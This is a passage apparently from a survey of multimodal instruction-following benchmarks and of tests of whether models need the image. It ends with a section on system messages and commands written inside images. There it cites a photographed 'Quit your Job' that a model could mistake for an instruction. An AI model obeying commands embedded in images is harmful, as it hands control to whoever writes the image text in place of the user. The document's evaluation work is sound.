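Researchers first built benchmarks from explicit constraints for text-only models. IFEval (2023) has 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint, such as a length limit, that a short program can check. Qian, Ye and colleagues (2024) note in *MIA-Bench* that IFEval revealed a large gap between GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. InfoBench, another text benchmark, covers more kinds of requirement by breaking 500 instructions into 2,250 simple questions, which a judge model answers for each response.

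### Weighted requirements in MIA-Bench

Qian and colleagues applied the same idea to images in MIA-Bench, which has 400 pictures from COCO, Flickr and two other collections. Each picture comes with a human-written instruction that usually combines several sub-instructions. The sub-instructions fall into eight kinds.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Description | Describe part of the picture |
| Length limit | Use exactly 60 words |
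| Mention | Highlight two similarities and one difference |
| Genre | Write a poem |
| Grammar | Use the present tense |
| Mathematics | Find the mistake in a solution |
| Perspective | Describe what the woman in the picture can see without turning round |
| Reading text | Give the price printed on a ticket |

Description, mathematics and reading text are mostly tasks, while length limits and grammar are constraints, so the overall score covers both. The weights of an instruction's sub-instructions add up to 10. A description is worth 6 points if there are two sub-instructions and 4 if there are more, because it usually takes up most of the response. GPT-4o receives the weighted list of sub-instructions and awards points for each.

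In one example, a dog sits with a man playing a guitar. The model has to imagine it is the dog and use bullet points and at most 20 words to list two objects it can see without moving its head.

| Response | Dog's view (4) | Two objects (2) | Bullet points (2) | Within 20 words (2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: a guitar and a car | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5: a person playing a guitar, and a black case | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
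| XComposer2: the guitar and the person playing it, in one line | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B: a microphone stand and a guitar | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Three models scored 8 for different reasons. GPT-4o misjudged what the dog could see, since the car is behind the man. InternVL named three things instead of two, and XComposer2 left out the bullet points. The totals also depend on the weights. If the four parts were worth 2.5 points each, GPT-4o would score 8.75 and the other two 7.5.

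Scores for some of the eight kinds look unreliable. On perspective, for example, GPT-4V scored 59.17% and the much weaker LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 90.00%, probably because few items test perspective.

### What six models can show

Qian and colleagues compared six models' ranks on MIA-Bench with their average ranks on MME, MMBench, MM-Vet, HallusionBench and two tests of harder reasoning, MMMU and MathVista.

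| Model | Rank on the other six benchmarks | Rank on MIA-Bench | MIA-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 88.58% |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 2 | 5 | 75.42% |
| GPT-4V | 3 | 2 | 86.11% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 4 | 4 | 75.61% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5 (tied) | 3 | 84.50% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5 (tied) | 6 | 70.63% |

They conclude that a model that does well on existing benchmarks does not necessarily follow instructions well. The two sets of ranks have a correlation of about 0.5, but with only six models the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.9. The table therefore can't show how closely the two abilities are related.

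A comparison of two of the models is more convincing. InternVL-Chat-V1.5 beat Claude 3 Opus on five of the six other benchmarks but scored nine points lower on MIA-Bench. Repeated grading changes scores by only about 1%, so inconsistent grading can't explain the gap. Claude may write better, which would help on the MIA-Bench instructions that are for poems or stories, but it also led by almost eight points on length limits, where writing quality should matter little. This pair shows that a model can be better on the usual benchmarks and worse at following instructions, though not how often this happens.

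Qian and colleagues also compared MIA-Bench with IFEval and found that multimodal models did not consistently rank in the same order as their underlying language models. A good text-only score therefore cannot reliably replace a test with images.

### Training for adherence and changing the judge

If adherence is partly separate from visual ability, training should be able to improve one without the other. To test this, Qian and colleagues had GPT-4V write five instructions for each of 1,000 COCO photographs, cleaned them up by hand, and had GPT-4V answer them. In a sample of 100 answers, 90 followed every part of the instruction. The researchers then trained LLaVA-NeXT-13B on the 5,000 examples.

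| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MIA-Bench, overall | 69.16 | 78.85 |
| MIA-Bench, length limits only | 69.88 | 86.80 |
| MIA-Bench, description only | 86.75 | 86.90 |
| MMBench | 70.6 | 68.6 |
| LLaVA-Bench, "in the wild" part | 85.8 | 83.4 |
| TextVQA (reading text in pictures) | 64.26 | 63.20 |
| VQAv2 | 82.80 | 82.58 |

The overall score rose by almost 10 points, with the largest gain on length limits and almost none on description. Scores on the other benchmarks, including two not shown here, fell slightly. This contrast is better evidence than the table of ranks that MIA-Bench measures something the other benchmarks largely miss. However, GPT-4V wrote the training instructions at the same five levels of difficulty that the researchers used for the test, so part of the gain may come from familiarity.

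Because GPT-4o was both the judge and the best model, Qian and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude 3 Opus. Claude gave GPT-4o 89.84 and itself 85.89, almost the same gap as before. They also tried four OpenAI models as judges of eight models. The rankings were the same except that one judge reversed sixth and seventh place. The scores varied much more, with GPT-4o getting 90.97 from one judge and 81.36 from GPT-4o-mini. The ranking is therefore fairly robust to the choice of judge, at least for models this far apart, but two MIA-Bench scores are comparable only if they come from the same judge.

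### Three ways of scoring in MM-IFEval

In 2025, Ding, Wu and colleagues introduced a harder benchmark, MM-IFEval, in *MM-IFEngine*. They argued that existing tests had become too easy, with nearly all models scoring above 80%, and that their constraints had little to do with the image. Whether the tests are too easy depends on how researchers run them, since only three of the 29 models in the original MIA-Bench paper scored above 80%.

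MM-IFEval has 400 items. In 300 of them, the model carries out an open-ended task under constraints on its output, such as writing a poem with four-line stanzas and a metaphor. The other 100 have a single right answer and depend more on perception. In one, the model must list the letters on a poster that would still be visible if the poster's right half were covered, in order and separated by commas. The benchmark has 32 types of constraint and averages 5.1 constraints per item, compared with 2.6 for MIA-Bench. A language model drafted the items from lists of tasks and constraints, and people checked them for conflicts.

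Ding and colleagues score the constraints in three ways.

| Constraint | Method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Write between 20 and 30 words | Rule-based check | A language model extracts the two limits, and a program counts the words |
| Do not mention any colour | Direct judgement | A judge model reads the response and decides whether it complies |
| Write in a sad tone | Comparative judgement | The model answers again without this constraint, and the judge compares the two responses |

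Programs are suited to checking counts and fixed formats, where judge models make avoidable mistakes. Direct judgement suits requirements that depend on meaning but have a clear yes or no answer. Tone is harder to judge because there is no exact standard for how sad a response must be, so the judge compares the response with the second one. This method could still penalise a model unfairly. If the picture shows a funeral, both responses may be equally sad, and the judge may see no sign that the model followed the instruction.

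People checked the automatic verdicts on 162 constraints from 30 items and agreed with 90.74% of them. The sample is small, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 94%.

The scores below are from 2025, and the models are no longer among the best.

| Model | Constraints on the output | Perception | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 44% | 64.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.5% | 44% | 61.7% |
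| Qwen2-VL-72B | 53.4% | 43% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.7% | 40% | 42.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 36.8% | 16% | 31.6% |

Qwen2-VL-72B answered only one fewer perception question correctly than GPT-4o but scored 18 points lower on the output constraints.

Ding and colleagues also used their pipeline to make training data. Each example paired a response that met most or all of the constraints with one that Qwen2-VL-7B had written without being given them. Training LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B to prefer the first response raised its score on the output constraints from 45.9% to 58.7%, while its perception score stayed at 21%. Its average on IFEval rose from 50.7% to 69.1%. IFEval is text-only and comes from another source, so familiarity with the test is less likely to explain this gain than the one in Qian and colleagues' experiment. The model's average on eight general benchmarks hardly changed.

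### Partial and all-or-nothing scores

A benchmark can give credit for each constraint met or only for responses that meet all of them. If a model meets each of five constraints 90% of the time, its partial score is 90%. If its errors are independent, the chance that it meets all five is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

so its all-or-nothing score is 59%. The gap depends on how the errors fall. If they always occurred together, in the same tenth of responses, the all-or-nothing score would be 90%. If no response ever contained more than one error, it would be 50%.

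The text benchmark IFEval has scores for both individual constraints and whole prompts. Ding and colleagues report that Qwen2-VL-7B met 52.5% of the constraints and fully satisfied 42.4% of the prompts. The gap is small because IFEval has only about 1.5 constraints per prompt, according to *IF-VidCap* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

The gap becomes much larger with more constraints. *VCIFBench*, the benchmark of instructions about videos, has 306 instructions that a model can satisfy, and its published figures imply about five constraints for each. Gemini 3 Pro met 86.6% of the constraints but satisfied only 52.9% of the instructions, close to the 49% or so expected if errors were independent. In about three quarters of its failures, Gemini broke just one constraint, often by running slightly over a word limit or leaving out a visual detail.

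All-or-nothing scores are better when one broken requirement makes the answer useless, such as when another program has to read it. They are less useful for comparing weak models because they give no credit for partial success. InternVL3.5-8B met every constraint in only 5.6% of the VCIFBench instructions, but it met nearly half of the constraints overall.

Grading errors also accumulate across constraints. If each check has the 90.74% agreement found for MM-IFEval and errors are independent, a response that meets all five of its constraints would pass only about 62% of the time. All-or-nothing scores therefore need very accurate checks.

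### Instructions spread over a conversation

Users often add constraints during a conversation and expect the model to remember them. *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models do this by adding up to six instructions to each of 71 existing conversations about images. Examples include using no more than four sentences, starting every sentence with S, and using the word "like" at least once. Each instruction applies to all later answers, and a program checks whether the model follows it.

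Across Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average share of instructions followed fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. However, as the conversation got longer, the number of instructions also rose from one to six.

Epstein and colleagues then repeated all the instructions at the end of the input, which helped separate remembering an instruction from being able to carry it out.

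| Model | Instructions spread through the conversation | Instructions also repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 97.4% |

Nearly all of Claude's failures disappeared. It could carry out the instructions but often lost track of them. People who rewrote the answers by hand followed 94% of the instructions, with a list of them also at hand.

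The models were also inconsistent. When each model answered every question four times, Gemini and GPT-4o followed all the instructions in all four answers for only 11% of questions, and Claude for 28%. Testing only one answer per question can therefore make a model look more dependable than it is.

The program checks only the form of the answers, so a wrong answer in the right form gets full marks, but it avoids judge bias. As a judge, GPT-4o rated its own instruction following slightly above Claude's, while the program scored Claude 12 points above GPT-4o.

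### Instructions about videos

Three benchmarks apply explicit constraints to video. IF-VidCap covers only captions, while VCIFBench and Video-IFBench, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced, cover a wider range of tasks. The table shows the model that fully satisfied the most instructions in each benchmark.

| | IF-VidCap | VCIFBench | Video-IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1,400 | 306 | About 1,500 |
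| Types of constraint | 27 | 40 | 39 |
| Best model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Partial score | 74.5% | 86.6% | 76.5% |
| All-or-nothing score | 27.8% | 52.9% | 54.5% |

On IF-VidCap, the combined answers of ten untrained undergraduates met 75.6% of the constraints but satisfied only 31.9% of the instructions, four points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A score far below 100% on this benchmark therefore does not necessarily mean that a model is poor. The students were better than Gemini at following format constraints (93.6% against 87.8%) and slightly worse on content (55.8% against 59.0%).

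Li and colleagues also tested models built for detailed captioning. Tarsier2-7B wrote plain text whenever the instruction required it, but followed only 0.2% of instructions to use JSON, a structured data format, and 1.1% of those to write a list. It satisfied 1.4% of the instructions overall. One would expect this from a model that has learned one fixed task and largely ignores the rest of the request. Its perfect score for plain text also shows that a model can meet a constraint simply because its default output already does.

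Video-IFBench deals with a problem that arises when a benchmark counts only constraints. In the banana example, "KITCHEN" is one word in capitals but doesn't name the fruit. Liu and colleagues first check whether the response addresses the task, and give it zero if it doesn't:

partial score = average of (*t* × share of constraints met)

Here *t* is 1 if the response addresses every required task and 0 otherwise. The all-or-nothing score also requires the response to meet every constraint.

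This check is particularly important for conditional instructions, where the model must work out from the video which of several requests applies. Gemini 3 Pro fully satisfied 59.2% of instructions with a single choice between branches and 46.0% of those with a tree of choices. Many models favoured the first branch. In one controlled test, the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-397B carried out the right task 76.5% of the time when the correct branch came first and 52.9% when it came third.

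More constraints also made instructions harder to satisfy. On instructions with one task, Gemini's all-or-nothing score fell from 62.7% with one to four constraints to 46.9% with nine or more, and Qwen3-Omni-30B's fell from 40.1% to 3.5%. Some decline is unavoidable because each extra constraint is another chance to fail. *VCIFBench* has better evidence that constraints can also interfere with one another. Across its ten models, responses had the required number of sentences 90% of the time when the instruction had at most three constraints, but 70% when it had six or more. The paper found that models often went over a limit to fit in required details, or left out details to stay within it.

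Constraints on content were harder than constraints on format in all three benchmarks. A model can write a numbered list without understanding the video, but it has to find the moment when the ingredients are mixed to describe only what happens afterward. Errors on content constraints may therefore be failures of vision.

GPT-5.4's results depended heavily on the set-up. It trailed Gemini 3 Pro by only one point on VCIFBench's all-or-nothing score but by more than 24 points on Video-IFBench. Conditional instructions account for much of the difference, but technical limits also restricted GPT-5.4 to 50 frames from each Video-IFBench video, while Gemini received one frame per second, or 600 frames for a ten-minute video.

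### Separate scores for the task and the constraints

Wang, Jiang and colleagues separate the two main kinds of failure more directly in *MMIFEvol*. A judge model gives each response one score for accuracy, regardless of form, and another for following the constraints, regardless of accuracy. A third score records whether the judge prefers the response to a reference answer.

In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted three giraffes when there were seven. Like "LEMON" in the banana example, its answer was wrong but followed the instruction, so it scored 0 for accuracy and 100 for instruction following. When Gemini 2.0 Flash had to name colours in exactly five words, it gave four and scored 75 for accuracy and 25 for instruction following.

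The two scores can change by very different amounts. When Wang and colleagues combined several tasks into one instruction, Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell from 66.9 to 64.6, while its following score fell from 72.7 to 39.9.

The exact figures may be unreliable. The paper gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B an instruction-following score of 82.8 in one table and 67.1 in another, apparently for the same untrained model on the same kind of instruction. Wang and colleagues also report correlations between accuracy and instruction following, but each seems to rest on only five levels of constraint difficulty, too few for a reliable estimate.

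They then trained three small models on 52,000 generated examples and tested them on MIA-Bench and MM-IFEval. The table shows the results for the version that included instructions with several tasks.

| Model | MIA-Bench, before → after | MM-IFEval, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 69.4 → 76.2 | 36.4 → 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.8 → 90.7 | 42.5 → 45.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 84.5 → 93.6 | 44.1 → 47.8 |

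A model with only 8 billion parameters can therefore score close to the maximum on MIA-Bench, so the benchmark has little room to distinguish stronger models. MM-IFEval leaves more room for improvement, at least for models of this size.

However, scores from different papers are hard to compare. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B on MIA-Bench, Qian and colleagues report 62.3, Ding and colleagues report 73.2, and Wang and colleagues report 69.4. The judge or the exact version of the model may have differed. So a gap of a few points between models in different papers is weak evidence that one follows instructions better.

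### Requirements of unequal importance

Most of these benchmarks treat every constraint as equally important. MIA-Bench weights them, but the researchers chose the weights, which don't reflect what a particular user cares about. For example, someone booking a hotel might need a room for four and only prefer a balcony, so a room for two with a balcony would meet half the constraints but be useless to them.

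*First Things First* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell essential requirements from preferences, using more than 3,500 requests about screenshots from shopping, booking and map apps. In some cases, only one option meets all the essential requirements. In others, several do, and the model must use the preferences to choose between them. In the rest, no option qualifies and the model should say so. In one example, the user needs a king-size bed and space for four, and would like a balcony. No room meets both requirements, but a model recommended one with two double beds and a balcony.

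The researchers tested each model twice, first with the request in everyday language and then with each requirement labelled as essential or optional.

| Model | Everyday language | Requirements labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.75% | 84.26% |
| GPT-5 | 80.86% | 82.49% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 66.57% | 67.72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 34.48% | 77.60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.05% | 57.69% |

Labels made little difference to the strongest models, so most of their remaining errors must have other causes. They greatly helped the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen. Ju and colleagues suggest that the 7B model could not tell the two kinds of requirement apart, while the 72B model treated every preference as essential. They may be right, but the low scores could also depend on the set-up. Before any training, the same 7B model scored 39.78% on about 350 questions, a tenth of the benchmark that the researchers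 describe as representative. With that many questions, chance alone is very unlikely to explain a difference of almost 19 points.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 rejected all the options in about 80% of the cases where none qualified. Models did far worse on the impossible instructions in VCIFBench. One instruction required the model to mention the ingredients visible in a cooking video while referring only to people and utensils. Of 1,000 responses to such instructions from ten models, only 60 pointed out a conflict. The models usually met some of the requirements and broke the others without comment. The two tests used different models, but the type of request probably matters too. It is easier to notice that no hotel room on a list fits than that two writing requirements contradict each other.

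## Testing whether the image was needed

Many constraints concern only the form of an answer, so a model can meet them without using the image. A model given a photograph and the instruction "Write a four-line poem about this scene" could write four lines about soft light and quiet streets. A judge that checked only the form would pass the poem, whatever the photograph showed.

An image-blind model receives the instruction but not the image, the reverse of an instruction-blind model. If it can score well on a test, a high score on that test is not evidence that a model used the image.

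### The highest score an image-blind model can reach

The ceiling works as it does for an instruction-blind model, with questions and images swapped. Suppose a test has Q questions and asks each one about the same number of images. If *p_q(a)* is the share of question *q*'s images for which answer *a* is correct, then:

ceiling = (1/Q) × Σ_q maxₐ *p_q(a)*

Take three questions, each asked about ten photographs:

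| Question | Correct answers | Best guess | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the banana? | yellow 8, green 1, brown 1 | yellow | 80% |
| How many bananas are there? | two 4, three 3, one 2, six 1 | two | 40% |
| Is there a knife? | yes 5, no 5 | either | 50% |

A model can score at most about 57% without using the pictures, so one that scores 55% may never have used them. With four yellow bananas, three green and three brown, that maximum would fall to 43%.

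The same question has to have different answers for different images. If a test has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers overall, but one question always has the answer "yes" and another always "no", a model without access to the images can still get everything right.

When each question appears with only one image, as in most recent benchmarks, the formula gives 100%, because a model could have memorised every answer. Researchers therefore remove the images instead and measure how well real models answer without them. The resulting score is only a lower limit on what guessing can achieve, since a model with more knowledge might guess better.

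### Pairs of similar images in VQAv2

Guessing without the image worked well on the first large visual question answering dataset. In *VQA*, the network given only the question scored within about seven points of the best model that also used the image. Goyal and colleagues found that "tennis" was correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. People had written the questions while looking at the pictures, so they asked about a clock tower only when there was one.

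VQAv2 was meant to keep models from scoring well without using the image. It pairs each question with two similar pictures that have different answers. A worker picked the second picture from 24 candidates, and ten other people then answered the question for it. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both pictures, so it gets at least one wrong.

The fix was incomplete because workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions, and for about 9% the usual answer to the new picture was the same as before. If each question is treated separately, these figures imply that a model ignoring the image could score at most roughly 60%, compared with 50% if all the pairs were perfect. Real models scored lower. The table shows scores for models trained and tested on the same version of the dataset.

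| | Original | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" every time | 27.38% | 24.04% |
| Network that sees only the question | 48.21% | 43.01% |
| Best model, with the image | 60.36% | 59.14% |

The advantage of seeing the image rose from about 12 points to 16. Some of the increase came from doubling the training data, because the advantage was just under 15 points with a training set of the original size.

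### How MMStar filtered its questions

Later benchmarks also contained many questions that a language model could answer from general knowledge. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) tested 22 text-only models on six of these benchmarks. Gemini Pro scored 42.9% on MMMU, where random guessing would give 22.1%. For 57.2% of the questions in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and 46.2% of those in AI2D, at least six of the eight largest models answered correctly. One question asked for the capital of Nebraska, and another asked "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?"

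The paper also defines two measures for a multimodal model:

- multi-modal gain = score with images − score without images
- multi-modal leakage = score without images − score of the underlying language model, or zero if this is negative

On MMMU, the open model Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% with images and 43.6% without them, while its underlying language model, Mixtral, scored 25.7%. Its gain from images was 1.2 points, and its leakage, the difference between its score without images and Mixtral's, was 17.9 points. The paper suggests that the multimodal training data for such models included test questions. That may explain part of the leakage, but Mixtral scored 35.1% when its prompt included two worked examples, which reduce refusals and format errors. Using that score would cut the leakage to 8.5 points.

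MMStar began with 22,401 questions from the six benchmarks and kept the 11,607 that no more than two of the eight largest models had answered correctly. This filter is stricter than SEED-Bench's, which removed a question only if every model answered it correctly. Three experts then selected 1,500 questions that they thought required the picture, with 250 in each of six areas.

Text-only models scored close to or below the 24.6% expected from guessing. For the eight models used to filter the questions, this was largely a result of the filtering, because at most a quarter of them could have been right on any question that was kept. The other 14 models, which scored between 7.2% and 26.4%, are better evidence, but all were smaller, so a stronger model might still have guessed more answers correctly.

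Refusals also distort the results, because a model that declines to answer without the image appears to rely more on it than a model that guesses. GPT-4V scored 57.1% on MMStar, with a gain of 43.6 points, which implies a score of 13.5% without images. If it had guessed at random instead of declining to answer, its gain would have been about 32 points.

### What current models score without images

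*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from several benchmarks without telling the models. MMMU-Pro is the harder version of MMMU, MicroVQA covers microscopy, and MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine. Each cell gives accuracy without the images, then with them.

| Model | MMMU-Pro | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% / 76.0% | 43.8% / 61.5% | 43.9% / 65.5% |
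| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% / 68.0% | 44.9% / 63.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% / 81.0% | 32.1% / 68.8% | 37.9% / 77.8% |

Asadi and colleagues report that, across six benchmarks and four models, models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without the images. That figure includes correct guesses. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, on which a model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy. The share is also much lower for Gemini 3 Pro in the table, between 47% and 55%. Still, scores of 45% to 50% without the images on MMMU-Pro, whose questions have four options, are far above chance.

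Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. This also removes many questions that do require the image. Even if every question required it, three models guessing independently among four options would between them answer 1 − (3/4)³ = 58% of the questions correctly.

The wording of the prompt also matters. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects. They think the model uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as though the image were there. The evidence doesn't establish that explanation, but it shows that a filter that asks models to guess can miss questions they can answer without the image.

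Another experiment shows more clearly how much the patterns can reveal about the answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Estimates of how many questions can be answered without images also depend on how researchers count them. *DatBench* ran 27 models without images and found that over 70% of VQAv2 samples were answerable. Some required common knowledge, such as the number of stages in a mosquito's development. Others could be guessed from what is typical, such as the colour of a toilet, or contained everything needed for a calculation. An open-ended question counted as answerable if at least one of the 27 models got it right. Under that rule, if one model guesses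 "yes" and another "no", both halves of a VQAv2 pair count as answerable, although no single model could get both right without the images.

In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) used a more careful comparison on MMStar. They ran three models with and without the images, and on 20.2% of the questions the models' average accuracy was the same both times. To see how often this would happen by chance, they shuffled the results without images across the questions, and the averages matched on 17.0%. The excess over chance was therefore only about three percentage points, mostly in mathematics and science.

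Most of the 303 questions where the image made no difference were still not easy to answer without it. On 164 of them, every model was wrong both with and without the image, and all three were right without it on only 26. GPT-5-nano gave no readable option in 67.5% of its replies without images, so a model more willing to guess might have answered more questions correctly. But MMStar's filter seems to have worked fairly well, at least against small models.

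Text-only accuracy varies widely across other benchmarks. *MMGist* (2026) reports 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 1% and 10% on a new benchmark without its images, so it is possible to write questions that models can rarely guess.

A few researchers now test models without the image and, separately, without the question. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark, does both. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) adds a run with neither, leaving only the answer options. A high score without the question suggests that the image or the options reveal the answer, and the run with neither can show how much the options contribute.

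### Constraints that depend on the image

All these tests compare short answers with a reference. Tests of instruction adherence have the same problem, because a model can satisfy a word limit, a layout or a genre without the picture. A vision-dependent constraint is one that a model can meet, or a judge can check, only by looking at the image. "Write a four-line poem" has no such constraint, but adding "that names the colour of the largest boat" introduces one.

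*Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (He, Ju and colleagues, 2026) argues that MM-IFEval mostly tests constraints of the first kind. In one item, the model plays the photographer and explains in a journal entry why it took the picture. Without the picture, the model wrote about a moment of stillness in busy city streets. The paper says this reply met the textual constraints, though the printed version seems to lack the bulleted lists that the instruction required. The general point is fair for the 300 MM-IFEval items about output, but the benchmark also includes 100 that depend on perception.

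Their own benchmark, VC-IFEval, has 300 items, each with an image, a task and several constraints. A model chose constraint types to suit each picture, turned them into specific requirements and checked them for conflicts. People then resolved ambiguities. There are ten types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Spatial | Describe only the objects in the upper-right quarter |
| Attribute | Explain what the brick wall's texture adds to the scene |
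| Comparison | Compare two vehicles by size, colour and purpose |
| Counting | Count the blue chairs |
| Text | Copy out the words on a billboard and explain them |
| Cause and time | Predict what will happen next |
| Mood | Explain how the lighting makes the scene calm or tense |
| Viewpoint | Describe the scene as a child on the swing would see it |
| Hypothetical | Say how the atmosphere would change at night |
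| Abstraction | Connect the scene to an idea such as isolation |

The first five types are hard to satisfy without the image, but the last five are easier to satisfy by guessing. For example, "it would be darker and quieter" describes most outdoor scenes at night. Several types also include a small visual task, so a model may break the constraint because it misread the image.

### How VC-IFEval scores an answer

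GPT-4o judges each item twice. First it looks at the image and decides whether the answer meets each constraint. Then it compares the answer with a second one that the same model wrote without the image, to decide whether seeing the image helped. The score averages the two results:

score = (1/2N) × Σᵢ (Cᵢ + Iᵢ)

Here N is the number of items, *Cᵢ* measures how well answer *i* meets its constraints, and *Iᵢ* is 1 if the image made the required difference and 0 otherwise.

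One example from the paper's annotation study shows a ski resort. The task is to describe the picture, and the five constraints include comparing how crowded the area near the lifts is and predicting what would happen if a lift stopped. One annotator thought the answer met three constraints, so *C* is 0.6. The item then scores (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8 if the image made a difference and 0.3 if it didn't. A second annotator accepted only two constraints, which would lower these scores to 0.7 and 0.2. The paper also describes *C* as a single pass-or-fail mark for each item. Under that reading, an answer that missed any constraint would score 0.5 or 0.

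He and colleagues used the same pipeline to make 10,000 training examples. They trained two models in two ways, first on good answers alone and then on pairs of better and worse answers. In most pairs, the worse answer came from an instruction with some of its constraints removed, and in the rest it came from an edited image.

| Model | VC-IFEval | MM-IFEval | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.3 | 54.3 | 83.2 |
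| after training on good answers | 63.0 | 55.0 | 82.1 |
| after training on pairs | 66.1 | 55.8 | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | 50.1 | 50.2 | 72.5 |
| after training on good answers | 53.3 | 50.9 | 73.2 |
| after training on pairs | 60.2 | 52.1 | 73.6 |

Qwen gained almost nine points on VC-IFEval while its MMBench score barely changed, so the training improved something that MMBench does not measure. Part of the gain probably comes from familiarity, because the training data and the test came from the same pipeline. When Qwen was trained on Ding and colleagues' pairs instead, its score rose only to 61.2.

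It is less clear whether the model learned to use the image more. Qwen reached 68.8 when the worse answers came from instructions with every constraint removed, but only 59.3 when they came from a model that had not seen the image. This suggests that most of the improvement was in meeting constraints, but the published results give only the combined score, which is not enough to confirm it.

### What the image half of the score rewards

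According to the paper's text, the second judgement is whether the answer satisfied the constraints better because of the image. The printed prompt sets a weaker test, in which GPT-4o only has to answer "Influenced" or "Not influenced". GPT-4o sees the two texts and which condition each came from, but not the image. An answer can therefore earn full marks on this half by including plausible visual details, even if they are wrong or break the instruction.

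Averaging makes this worse. Four imaginary models show what can happen:

| Model | Constraints met | Image made a difference | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes every picture and ignores the constraints | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Meets every constraint by luck, without looking | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Does both half the time, on the same items | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Does both every time | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

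The first three get the same score for quite different behaviour, so LLaVA-NeXT's 50.1 before training could reflect any mixture of them. Multiplying *C* and *I* for each item would give credit only to answers that pass both checks, and reporting *C* and *I* separately would show which check a model fails.

The second model might not score zero, either. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models often described images they had not been given. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reported a Texas number plate, "BYR 3342", without having been shown a photograph. If a model ignores images and invents a new scene each time, its two answers will differ in their details, and a judge that can't see the picture may well decide that the image influenced one of them. A model that instead declines to answer without the image also has an advantage, since almost any answer it gives with the image will look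 influenced by it.

Both halves also depend on GPT-4o. He et al. report that people agreed with it on 90% of constraint judgements and 92% of comparisons. But they checked 400 training examples, not benchmark items, and for the constraints they looked only at the worse answer in each pair. The 90% is therefore weak evidence of how often the judge passes a good-looking answer that breaks a constraint. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the image influenced the answer, since a judge that always output "Influenced" might do almost as well.

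GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL agreed on 86% of the constraint judgements, so the results don't depend entirely on one judge, though both can make the same mistake. He et al. acknowledge that relying on GPT-4o is a limitation and say that programs can't check these constraints. But programs could check some types. For example, if people counted the blue chairs in advance, a program could compare the number in the answer with that count.

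A benchmark could adapt VQAv2's pairs to test adherence with less reliance on a judge. It could give the same instruction, such as to write a four-line poem that names the colour of the boat, with a photograph of a red boat and another of a blue one. An image-blind model that chose one colour could satisfy the instruction for only one picture. A program could count the lines and look for the right colour word. The instruction would have to allow only one colour, so that a poem mentioning both would not pass for both pictures.

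## System messages, user requests and text inside images

Most multimodal benchmarks assume that the user writes the whole instruction. In real products, the company deploying the model usually adds a system message, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's request. The image may contain commands too, so the model also has to work out whose words count as instructions. For example, a jeep in VisIT-Bench has "Quit your Job" on its wheel cover, and the user asks for a song title based on that advice. The model should use the words as material for the title, not treat them as a command.

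### Whose instructions count

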